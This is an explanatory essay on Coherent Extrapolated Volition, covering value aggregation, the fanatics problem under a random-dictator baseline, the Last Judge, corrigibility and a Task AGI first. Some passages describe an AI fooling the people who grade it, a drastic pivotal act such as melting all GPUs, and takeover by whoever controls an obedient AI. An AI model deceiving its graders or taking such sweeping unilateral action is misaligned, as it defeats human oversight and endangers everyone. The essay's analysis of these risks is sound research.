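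When the AI combines people's values, it may find some that people refuse to trade for anything else. One person might think that nobody may ever pollute the environment excessively, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. The AI can't weigh these values against each other if it treats both as infinitely strong, but if it limits their strength, it misrepresents both people.

Many designers may not realise they are making such choices. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik write in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on combining different people's values, often implicitly.

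If people knew the rule for who counts, they would also have a reason to change who is alive. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum warned that people could alter society's values to bias an AI that follows them. GCRI's summary mentions fertility policy and even genocide as possible methods. If every living person has one vote, a government could gain influence over the far future by raising its birth rate or killing its opponents before the AI starts. Counting the dead would reduce the incentive to kill people, an argument for including them that Arbital's entry doesn't mention.

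Baum concluded that these decisions can matter more than whether an AI consults society at all. That seems right for CEV, but a wrong initial choice need not be permanent. If enough living people come to care about animals or future generations, they can extend the base to include them. The groups in most danger are those that nobody already in the base cares about.

### Why start with everyone and not with each person?

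The AI could avoid counting votes by following each person's extrapolated wishes in that person's own affairs. Yudkowsky didn't want to start there because he saw the step from collective to individual wishes as a "one-way hatch" that would permanently set the rules dividing people.

Babies show why those rules matter. Yudkowsky doubted that a six-month-old has any wish to grow into an adult human. That goal comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into an immensely capable baby, and its parents could object only if the baby's own wishes allowed it. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also lack any wish for what others would call a rescue.

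He accepted that later generations might see nothing wrong with super-babies and might call him a bastard for threatening their free will. He thought the majority could then correct him, and he preferred that to settling the question himself in the first program.

The hatch argument leaves out the irreversible steps a collective can take. A majority that can free individuals can also strip a minority of its votes, leaving the minority no way to get them back.

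Christian Rovner, the correspondent who disliked the idea of CEV coercing people, also worried that nothing in the procedure ruled it out. Yudkowsky told him that his discomfort came from believing in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone else thinks. But an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied that he would want it to have power over the minority themselves, but not over him.

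Rovner's answer is better than Yudkowsky's question allowed for, because a right to be left alone gives its holder no power to run other people's lives. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean starting from individual wishes, and told Rovner to go one step further and not impose his libertarianism on humankind. That reply treats a ban on coercion as another form of coercion, but the ban coerces only people who want to coerce others. Yudkowsky's reply works better for babies and people who can't speak for themselves, because someone has to decide what leaving them alone means.

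### A majority that doesn't care

Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if only 20% of humanity were nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% would be too selfish to vote themselves into everlasting hell, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. This wouldn't harm any of the six billion voters, and the victims wouldn't exist yet, so only the 20% would speak for them. The majority might also remove the 20% from the extrapolation base or make sure they grew up selfish too.

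Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, though he called his grounds for this "worthless reasoning". He also asked what people who call humanity rotten are comparing it with. Their idea of something nicer came from a human mind, so an AI might find it there. This suggests the AI could find kindness in some people, but it doesn't show that kindness would win the vote. He admitted that, as he then understood CEV, it was "a real possibility" that a selfish majority would win.

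Yudkowsky still refused to write a bill of rights into CEV, because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also disliked the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more votes, because he thought programmers who defined wisdom and kindness would be taking over the world by proxy.

The estimate of three mistakes in ten implies that up to seven of the rights would be correct. One mistaken right could do more harm than seven good ones prevent, but Yudkowsky didn't argue that it would. A ban on torturing created minds seems unlikely to be one of the three mistakes. The programmers could also allow a very large majority to repeal the rights. The rights would then protect a minority against a majority of 80% but not one of 99%.

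The programmers' one other remedy would be to reject the result and start again. They might then extrapolate an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of very nice people. Yudkowsky allowed them about three tries, which he described as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of three options takes about 1.6 yes-or-no decisions. Sixteen tries, or four bits, would in his view be a sign that the team was incompetent.

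It is odd to forbid programmers to ban torture but let them replace humanity's wishes with those of an imaginary population of altruists. Yudkowsky might say that a ban fixes part of the answer in advance, whereas the altruists would still have to work one out. But substituting the altruists would overrule everyone alive, while banning torture would overrule only people who wanted to torture somebody.

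### A veto for the contributors

Arbital's later entry describes a worse version of the same case, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily create artificial people and hurt them. The majority also enjoy ruling like gods so much that even a strong objection from the minority can't outweigh their enjoyment.

Under the simple weighing from the lake example, if 10 people out of 100 object with full strength, their weight is 10. The other 90 outweigh them if each person's enjoyment has a strength above about 0.11. A minority's strong feelings therefore protect the victims only if the majority is close to indifferent.

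The entry suggests a check in three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, as it would without a check.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve or reject the first result but not amend it. If they approve, the AI acts on it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this second result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

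The AI has to remove some strategic thinking from these predictions. Extrapolated people who knew about the check might shape their wishes to get past it, so the AI predicts what they would wish for if they weren't worried about it. The contributors have to judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow, and mustn't reject it just because they would like the second one better.

Someone who objected to the third stage would be demanding that the AI respect the part of her that wouldn't respect anyone else. According to the entry, this is poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when the contributors do the same to them. The entry also argues that fairness doesn't oblige anyone to run an AI they would regret having built.

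The check gives up only some fairness. The contributors can't write laws for everyone else or award themselves galaxies. Their votes can lead to only three results: the first extrapolation, the second one or a shutdown. That choice carries at most 1.6 bits of information, but it could settle the fate of billions of people, and nobody elected the contributors. Because the check weights people by contribution, a wealthy funder could have more say than thousands of smaller donors.

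The check also works only if the contributors are kinder than the majority, and funding or programming an AI doesn't guarantee that they will be. If they, too, would be content to own artificial people, they will approve the first result, leaving the victims unprotected. The third stage has the same definition problem that made Yudkowsky reject giving kind people extra votes, because somebody has to tell the AI what counts as caring about others.

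The entry asks why the team doesn't also use this check to include animals, if it is good enough to include all humans. The contributors could reject the animals' result if it was terrible and then try humans alone. The entry answers that animals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead. So the team would be leaving animals out because they have no political power, even though it could include them safely.

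### A parliament that fanatics could hold to ransom

The entry's main protection for minorities is a parliament. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is right. A theory's delegates can use most of their limited influence on a decision that matters greatly under that theory. Similarly, vegans could protect animals without seizing control of the AI, because they would care a great deal about stopping harm to animals and most people would gain little from causing it.

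If the delegates just counted votes, 51% of them could ignore the rest. So they have to bargain as if the result will be random, with each position's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. A group with 1% of the votes then has something to bargain with, because the others must treat it as having a 1% chance of getting everything it wants. The parliament doesn't actually draw lots, but the delegates must expect that if talks break down, they will get what they would get if one randomly chosen person became dictator (the random-dictator baseline).

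Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a superintelligence should have, found that this rule can give a few fanatics control of the future. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) considers a tiny group that believes everyone else is a heretic and wants the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They want this because they sincerely think heretics deserve it, not as a bargaining tactic. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from extrapolating anyone badly.

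Suppose the fanatics are 1% of humanity. Everyone else rates the future they want at +1, an empty world at 0, and the fanatics' hell at −100. If a randomly chosen person became dictator, the expected value for each of the others would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is slightly worse than an empty world, so they would accept a worthless future to avoid the gamble. If the fanatics want exactly the reverse of what the others want, they have no reason to offer anything better.

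Smaller groups need a worse hell to have the same power:

| Fanatics' share of humanity | How the others rate the fanatics' hell | What each of the others expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 |
| 1% | −10,000 | 0.99 − 100 = −99.01 |
| 0.01% | −100 | 0.9999 − 0.01 = +0.9899 |
| 0.01% | −10,000 | 0.9999 − 1 = −0.0001 |

The second row shows how the parliament could agree on something worse than extinction. The others would accept a guaranteed punishment that they rate at −50, because they expect −99.01 without a deal. The fanatics might accept it too, if they prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment for the heretics to a 1% chance of the full one. The two sides wouldn't necessarily settle on −50, and a tough negotiator might get something milder, but the rules allow that outcome.

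Cederborg thought the lesser punishment could be almost unlimited, as long as the AI could think of something far worse to compare it with. In his example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then tortures them for 10^15 subjective years. A more intelligent AI would probably be better at inventing punishments, which would strengthen the fanatics' position.

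A later reviewer thought numbers like these had distracted some readers and suggested a version with five people, some cake and a sadist who wants to spank the others. Suppose each of the other four rates cake at +1 and a hard spanking at −6. With a random dictator, the expected rating for each of them is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.4, so they would rather agree to a mild spanking that they rate at −0.3, although all four would prefer no cake and no spanking.

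The same rule lets the vegans protect animals and the fanatics punish heretics, because it gives power to people with intense wishes, whatever they wish for. Almost everyone strongly opposes the fanatics, so Yudkowsky's 2004 rules on coherence would have blocked them, but he had already stopped treating those rules as part of the initial dynamic.

### The concession, and a right over wishes about yourself

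In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's entry agreeing with Cederborg and calling the problem "more-than-sufficient reason" not to bargain from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem and scream about it, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. In any case, he thought people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even after long deliberation.

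The concession rules out one baseline but leaves open what should replace it. If the AI did nothing when talks failed, the fanatics could no longer threaten anyone with hell. But if every group had to agree, the fanatics could still block all help, because they prefer an empty world to one full of happy heretics. Letting a large majority overrule them would prevent this, but the same majority could then overrule the vegans.

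Cederborg proposed limiting which wishes count. In his example, the AI would consider other people's wishes about a man called Steve only if they show concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering them. Everyone in the extrapolation base would have the same protection. The AI would exclude the fanatics' wish to see Steve suffer before the bargaining began, so they could not trade it for a lesser punishment.

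This deals with the fanatics and gives nobody special treatment, but it has some gaps. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul, and the AI would have to decide whether that counts as concern for Steve's well-being. Cederborg thought any common-sense reading of the terms would be enough, which is probably true for the worst cases. Ordinary justice is less straightforward, because a murderer may not approve of anyone's wish to lock him up, and that wish is mainly about his victims' well-being rather than his own.

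The rule also protects only people already in the extrapolation base. The selfish majority wanted to torture minds that didn't exist yet. Their wish isn't about Steve or any other living person, so the rule wouldn't block it. To protect created minds, the designers would have to extend the rule to anyone the AI might bring into existence.

Cederborg drew a much broader conclusion from his example. He argued that any AI that does what a group wants is extremely dangerous for individuals, because each person has almost no influence over the group's wishes about them. He applied this to every version of CEV and to an AI that follows majority votes, an idea he attributed to a tweet by Elon Musk. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he extended the argument to other proposals.

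That goes further than the example supports. If nearly everyone wishes Steve well and the AI doesn't reward extreme threats, he may be safe even with very little influence of his own. But he would depend on other people's goodwill, and he couldn't leave if he lost it.

### Could CEV be worse than extinction?

Coherent Extrapolated Volition could turn out worse than extinction even if the AI did exactly what its builders intended. If the majority were selfish, humanity might survive and enjoy itself while torturing far more minds than there had ever been people. If the AI used a parliament with a random-dictator baseline, nearly everyone could end up in a future that they rate as worse than an empty world. Cederborg writes in an Effective Altruism Forum profile that the outcome of successfully building the parliamentary version would be "massively worse than extinction", and that nobody noticed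 the flaw for over a decade.

In one respect, an AI that follows CEV is more dangerous than one with an alien goal. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would probably kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep people alive and suffering. CEV makes an AI's goals depend on what people want, and some people want others to suffer.

How likely this is depends on how many cruel wishes would survive extrapolation. Fred gave up his plan to kill Steve because he already believed that hatred never justifies killing. A fanatic may have no such belief, and the person he wishes he were may be even more zealous. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg pointed out that the idea that heretics deserve eternal torture recurs throughout human history. Many who held it may have been wrong about God, in which case knowing more would help. But nobody can say it would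 help all of them, and under the random-dictator baseline, a very small number who still wanted heretics tortured could be enough.

A different baseline, the contributors' veto, or Cederborg's rule could make such an outcome less likely. But the veto depends on the contributors' kindness, and Cederborg's rule doesn't cover created minds. To rule out the outcome, the builders would have to forbid some kinds of cruelty from the start, whatever the majority wanted. In 2004, Yudkowsky told Rovner that he wasn't wise enough to write a list of such prohibitions.

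## Could it be built and checked, and should it be tried first?

Even if the builders agreed whose wishes to count and which kinds of cruelty to forbid, they would still have to turn Coherent Extrapolated Volition into something a machine could run, find out whether it worked, and decide whether to try it with their first superintelligence or leave it for later.

### Why nobody could simply program it

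An ordinary program carries out steps that its programmer already understands. A programmer can write payroll software because she could, with enough patience, work out each salary by hand. Nobody can work out by hand what Fred would think about AI after decades of study, so she has no steps to write down. Yudkowsky judged the attempt "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

In Yudkowsky's sketch, the AI reads Fred's brain, adds whatever else it knows, does "something complicated" and produces an account of Fred's volition. Calling the middle step "extrapolation" doesn't guarantee that the account reflects what Fred wants. A program could model a potted plant in Fred's place, decode the waving of its leaves and output the result as Fred's volition. This program would run without error, although Yudkowsky expected Fred to object.

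He hoped to avoid this by having the AI predict the result of an experiment on Fred's mind, which is a question of fact. Predicting the result takes intelligence but no moral judgement, which is needed instead when choosing the experiment.

Arbital's entry warns that even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to carry values. For example, someone can learn the same facts about a famine from a table of figures or an hour of film, but end up with different wishes depending on which she sees. A builder who picks the film because it "really" informs people is already judging how people ought to respond to suffering.

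The entry suggests that builders might first need an AI that does what they know they mean, so they could tell it to carry out CEV. But that ability is also too complicated to write out, so the AI would have to learn it. CEV would then depend on an AI that understands instructions, which would in turn depend on a system for learning goals. If that system learns a slightly wrong idea of what people mean by "informed", the AI will use the wrong idea to extrapolate everyone's volition, and may then rewrite its own code based on the result.

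CEV is also circular, because the AI is supposed to predict what people will regret, but its own actions will be among the biggest influences on what happens. Suppose it predicts that people will regret giving up farming, so it keeps the farms going. The people who grow up on those farms never give up farming and never regret it, and some may hate the work. The AI has then acted on the regrets of people who will never exist. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of calculation that would keep this loop from repeating forever.

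Programmers could tinker with the first version for years, and it could improve itself in obvious ways before rewriting itself completely. That is a reasonable way to develop difficult software, as long as nobody else finishes a dangerous AI first.

### When a prediction might be a person

To predict what Fred would think after fifty more years, an AI may need a model of Fred so detailed that the model thinks and feels. The AI would then have created a second Fred, and deleting the model afterwards might kill this second person. To learn whether people would regret a war, the AI might have to put simulated people through one. If it simulated a hundred possible futures for each of eight billion people before acting, it would create 800 billion such lives.

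Yudkowsky pointed out that he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his head. Most of us do this when we know a friend will refuse anchovies. He also thought an AI might find shortcuts that people would miss. For example, predicting that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now seemed impossible to him, but he allowed that he might have overlooked a creative way to do it.

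But we can predict that the friend will refuse anchovies because it has happened before. CEV depends on how people would respond to arguments that nobody has made yet, and past behaviour doesn't settle that as directly. So the predictions that matter most for CEV may need the most detailed models.

Builders could forbid the AI to run any model that might be conscious. Yudkowsky worried that this would keep the AI from investigating some of the questions it most needs to answer, including what makes a simulation conscious. He had no solution yet and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." The builders would have to answer that question themselves before consulting anyone's extrapolated wishes. A rule that was too loose could let the AI harm enormous numbers of simulated people, and one that was too strict might stop it from extrapolating anyone's wishes.

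### Attempts at an exact definition

A few researchers have tried to replace Yudkowsky's poetic wording with something exact. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) outlined a formal version of the approach Bostrom had named. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously bring about something terrible. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

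That bar is low and easier to discuss than perfection, but the reward button and the smiling faces both fail it. Suppose an AI must do whatever a large majority of a thousand computer copies of one thoughtful person would recommend, after discussing it for as long as they liked in comfortable surroundings. This replaces "thought faster" and "knew more" with a definite situation. The AI could skip running the discussion if it could estimate the outcome well enough, just as a mathematician can put limits on a number without calculating every digit.

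The definition still leaves the builders to choose the person, and it doesn't specify what happens if the copies go mad or talk one another into a shared delusion. A slightly different setup might also produce a different recommendation. Someone who only wants a "not terrible" future can accept any result that sensible versions of the procedure might give. The procedure is much less satisfactory as a way to learn what humanity wants, because all thousand copies are of the same person.

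Two other attempts came up in the discussion of *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). The commenter Mitchell Porter called June Ku's MetaEthical.AI the best blueprint he had seen for something like CEV. He described it as a schema that still needed filling in, and said its assumptions needed criticism from all directions. He couldn't see anybody refining it. Ku's design relies on stronger assumptions about the nature of morality than Christiano's does, so people who reject those assumptions have less reason to trust it.

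The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described her own approach, PreDCA, in the same discussion. Her AI treats the universe as if it were running programs, and looks for those that were already running before the AI was switched on. Some of these programs behave like agents with goals, and the AI tries to work out their goals. This guards against the AI altering people instead of helping them, because nothing it does can change which programs were running before it started.

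Kosoy acknowledged that it is hard to define which programs are "running" and which are "agentic", but thought her mathematical framework could do so at least approximately. She looks for agents that could have prevented the AI from being switched on. Taken literally, this criterion might exclude babies, whom CEV would include. Her approach assumes that such agents have approximately well-defined utility functions. Yudkowsky answered that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV.

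Even a perfect definition wouldn't produce a machine that follows it. Asking a language model to do what a wise person would want after years of reflection wouldn't solve this problem if the model was trained only to predict text, because it would write whatever is likely to come after that request. Nobody has written down the conclusions of that reflection, so the available text contains only guesses at them. If you asked the same model for blueprints of a working fusion power plant, a good prediction would likewise be fiction, because nobody has built one.

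Further training can make a model do more than continue a text, but only if the trainers can recognise a good answer. Yudkowsky thought this requirement made CEV so difficult. Builders can safely collect data only while the AI is fairly weak, but they must rely on what it learned once it is much more intelligent and has options nobody had considered. It can't learn what humans really want from any observation, because it could fool the people who grade its answers, or even disassemble them.

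The builders could test some of the AI's predictions. If it predicts that Fred would prefer box B if he knew what was inside, they can open the boxes and ask him. If it can't predict the moral judgements people make today, the project should fail early and harmlessly, as Yudkowsky expected in 2004. But the builders can't wait fifty years to find out whether Fred grows up as predicted. And to check a prediction of what a wiser humanity would want, they would already need to know the answer they built the AI to find.

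### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's general rule was that builders shouldn't trust anything until they see that it works better than they do. This applies even to parts that have all passed their own tests, since they may not work together. Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the builders should therefore verify that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. They could hide some faults in a design and see whether the AI finds more of them than they can. But this would test it only on the kinds of mistakes people already know how to make, and the most important mistake may be of another kind.

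As a further precaution, he considered appointing a Last Judge, a person "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness" who would look at the predicted outcome once and could only approve it or stop it. He thought this would be hard to set up safely, and left open whether a finished theory would need it. But he relied on the idea when Rovner worried about coercion, replying that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things, though the Last Judge would have to approve them first. Since he wouldn't write any rights into the first program, this one person might be the only protection for the victims of a cruel majority.

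The judge can't ask for changes because of Yudkowsky's rule: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Programmers may dissolve the AI, vote on dissolving it or leave the decision to the judge. He thought anyone was entitled to refuse to take part in something, but not to steer the result.

If people can use an off switch often enough, they can steer the outcome by rejecting versions they dislike, so Yudkowsky's limit of about three tries matters. Programmers could also steer the outcome without rejecting anything, by learning the judge's tastes and designing a version they expect her to like.

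Arbital's entry describes a drastic way to stop information from leaking out, in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if she answers no. This would give her an obvious reason to say yes. If she still said no, the programmers would learn only that she had rejected the outcome, which would prevent them from tailoring the next version to her complaints but also from finding out what had gone wrong and fixing it.

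### Should the past have a veto over the future?

Yudkowsky asked what would have happened if Americans in 1800 could have looked at America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad to see slavery gone. Others would have been horrified that federal law had forced this on every state. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. A Last Judge from 1800 could have stopped that whole future because of interracial marriage.

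He expected a future after superintelligence to shock us as well, "because things will get better". He may be right, but a dreadful future could also shock us. The judge has to tell the two kinds of shock apart using the moral outlook that CEV is supposed to improve.

Yudkowsky's super-babies example shows how hard this could be. He asked anyone willing to serve as Last Judge to imagine looking at the super-babies' future. The judge sees the bereft parents weeping, but also reads wise essays in moral philosophy explaining why the infants had every right to go their own way.

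The judge's job would be easier if she had to reject only the most obvious disasters, such as a world where everybody was dead or in constant agony. Someone from 1800 who followed that instruction could have approved the year 2000 despite being disgusted by it. But the judge would also approve a world like the one in "With Folded Hands", where people are safe but have lost their liberty, unless her instructions mentioned liberty too. Each addition to the instructions would give the programmers' values a little more influence over the result.

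She would also depend on the AI to show her the future. Nobody can inspect a whole civilisation, so the AI would have to select and summarise, and a system that misunderstands people might leave out the things she would object to. Arbital's entry mentions that the simulated future might also contain things that could disrupt the mind of anyone who saw them. Somebody would have to filter these out, and the AI she was supposed to be checking might be the only candidate clever enough to do it.

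The alternative is to run the program without looking at its answer first. In the entry's example, the ancient Greeks do this because they don't trust themselves to leave the answer alone. Their program contains a mistake that appears only when a superintelligence runs it, and the superintelligence turns their world into paperclips. If they had looked, they might have caught the mistake, but they might also have rejected a good future because it had no glorious deaths in battle.

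To see what the choice depends on, suppose, with invented numbers, that CEV has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of containing a fatal mistake. Suppose also that the judge stops nine out of ten bad futures, but is so easily shocked that she stops half of the good ones too.

| | Good future goes ahead | Disaster goes ahead | Judge stops the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | 70% | 30% | 0% |
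| The judge looks | 35% | 3% | 62% |

If people can safely try again after a stop, the judge is well worth having because she cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 3%. But if a reckless rival will switch on a lethal AI the following week, she halves humanity's chance of a good future. With these figures, having the judge look improves the chance of a good future only if more than about 56% of stops eventually lead to one.

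The contributors' check might lead to fewer good futures being rejected out of shock, because the voters are extrapolated people, who may be less easily horrified than living ones. But the AI has to extrapolate the voters too, so if it has misunderstood what "know more" means, it will probably make the same mistake about them as about everybody else. A living judge may be narrow-minded, but she isn't a product of the extrapolation she is checking.

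### A smaller job first

A "no" from the judge does much less harm if nobody else is about to destroy the world, which is one reason to postpone CEV until the immediate danger has passed. According to Arbital's entry, CEV might suit a project's second AI, and the first should probably be a Task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited, specified tasks under human direction. If general AI is twenty years away or less, the entry recommends planning for a Task AGI that performs some relatively simple "pivotal act", one large enough to end the immediate danger. Everyone would agree in advance to try CEV next.

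The usual example of a limited task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate. This would take technology far beyond what people have, but the task is small, and anyone can see when it is finished. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call the ability to get such a task done safely "strawberry alignment".

Making identical strawberries has no practical use, so the real task would have to be something else. Yudkowsky expected that between three months and two years after the first teams became able to build dangerously powerful AI, too many others would be able to build it as well. Somebody would have to use that time to stop the rest. To illustrate how drastic the act would have to be, he suggested releasing microscopic machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on. He added that he didn't intend to do this. It would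 be harder to do safely than the act he had in mind, which he didn't name, and no government would find either acceptable.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that humanity might then have a stable period, much like MacAskill and Ord's long reflection, in which no one could destroy the world with AI and people could work out what to do next. He thought this might take only a few calendar years if very fast computer copies of human brains did the thinking. The institute had argued in 2017 that making irreversible decisions about the distant future under severe time pressure would probably be catastrophic.

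Builders can aim for either of two kinds of AI. One pursues what humanity would want on reflection, as CEV proposes, and so needs no supervisor. The other only partly shares people's values but does what they ask and lets them correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. In the 2022 discussion, Yudkowsky called CEV "much, much, much more difficult" than corrigibility to train into a dangerously intelligent system.

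He added that he had written CEV off for a first attempt at superintelligence, because there was "negative room, to give away to luxury targets like CEV". He was ruling it out only as a first step, and in the same discussion he still called CEV his informal attempt at stating what people really want. He expected the smaller job, strawberry alignment, to be too hard as well, and thought "we'll just die".

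In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be the first thing a superintelligence ran. Under his later plan, the Task AGI first has to save people from extinction. CEV comes afterwards, to keep the survivors from settling permanently on the wrong values.

### Is the smaller job really easier?

Kosoy wasn't convinced. She argued that the idea of what an agent wants is natural and may have quite a short mathematical description. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" isn't like that, because an AI needs to know a great deal about people to tell which side effects they would mind.

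Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, thought that limited impact and corrigibility couldn't be defined without a lot of information about human values. Bensinger had suggested making an AI that thinks only about one small volume of space. Wentworth replied that if such an AI built microscopic machines in a one-metre cube and ignored everything outside, he would expect it to release as much heat into its surroundings as a nuclear weapon.

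Bensinger's answer was to limit the AI in other ways too. It should be only slightly more capable than people, and its operators could put the cube in Antarctica, or perhaps on the Moon, and watch for dangerous waste. The waste might still be harmful, but an AI that never thought about the outside world wouldn't design it to do harm or escape notice. The AI would also be easier to switch off, since it wouldn't be thinking about its operators or itself. He admitted he didn't know how to make an AI restrict its thoughts like this.

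He granted that a Task AGI might turn out to be harder than CEV, but his main argument was about time. He couldn't see anyone getting CEV running within a few months or years of first learning to build AGI, whereas he thought that trying limited tasks was risky but might work.

Bensinger also thought that rushing CEV and getting it 95% right was more dangerous than rushing a strawberry machine and getting that 95% right, because an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way could make them suffer. Kosoy imagined an AI that had learned that people don't want to die and kept them alive forever with no sensations, though she didn't think this very likely. Wentworth added that the outcome depends on where the 5% error falls. An AI whose picture of what people want is off by 5% everywhere may still produce a future within 5% of the best one available, but an AI that is right in 95% of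 situations and wildly wrong in the rest could ruin everything.

### Who gives the obedient AI its orders?

Porter objected to the order of steps. As he saw it, the first organisation with a Task AGI would take over the world and keep everyone else from building a rival while it worked out what to do with its unlimited power. He doubted that flawed human beings could do this for long without a disaster, because they would be tempted to use the AI for purposes unrelated to safety. Destroying GPUs wouldn't stop rivals forever, because people can do the same calculations on other machines. The organisation would therefore have to keep watching everyone, and would become a kind of world government.

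CEV was meant to avoid this by giving no one the power to command the AI. Porter wanted researchers to work out the theory and share it widely before anyone built a superintelligence, so that whoever built one first would know what to do. He thought existing AI systems could help finish the theory, and that people would either finish it quickly or not at all.

Bensinger agreed that a Task AGI would bring serious risks and temptations. But he argued that a team that rushed to launch CEV would have just as much control over the world and less time to decide what to do with it. The first task would let humanity wait without obliging it to, so people could go ahead with CEV soon afterwards if it turned out to be easy. He thought the Task AGI's operators could use the time to seriously debate with the rest of the world whether CEV was a good idea and which version was best.

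He also thought the operators would have little reason to grab everything for themselves, because the universe contains far more than enough for everyone. That might satisfy people who want to be rich, but it wouldn't satisfy somebody like Dennis, who wants to own the world, or an official who honestly believes that other people's freedom is too dangerous.

Arbital's entry suggests that people could agree on CEV now and set up commitments and checks so that whoever builds the later AI keeps to the agreement. This would be easiest while several groups are still strong enough to insist on it. After a successful pivotal act, the operators might be the only people with a superintelligence, and if it was obedient, it would help them break the agreement if they asked. Its builders could design it to accept only the agreed task, or to require the consent of several independent parties before it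 did anything, but they would have to do so before the AI removed everyone else's power to demand these restrictions.
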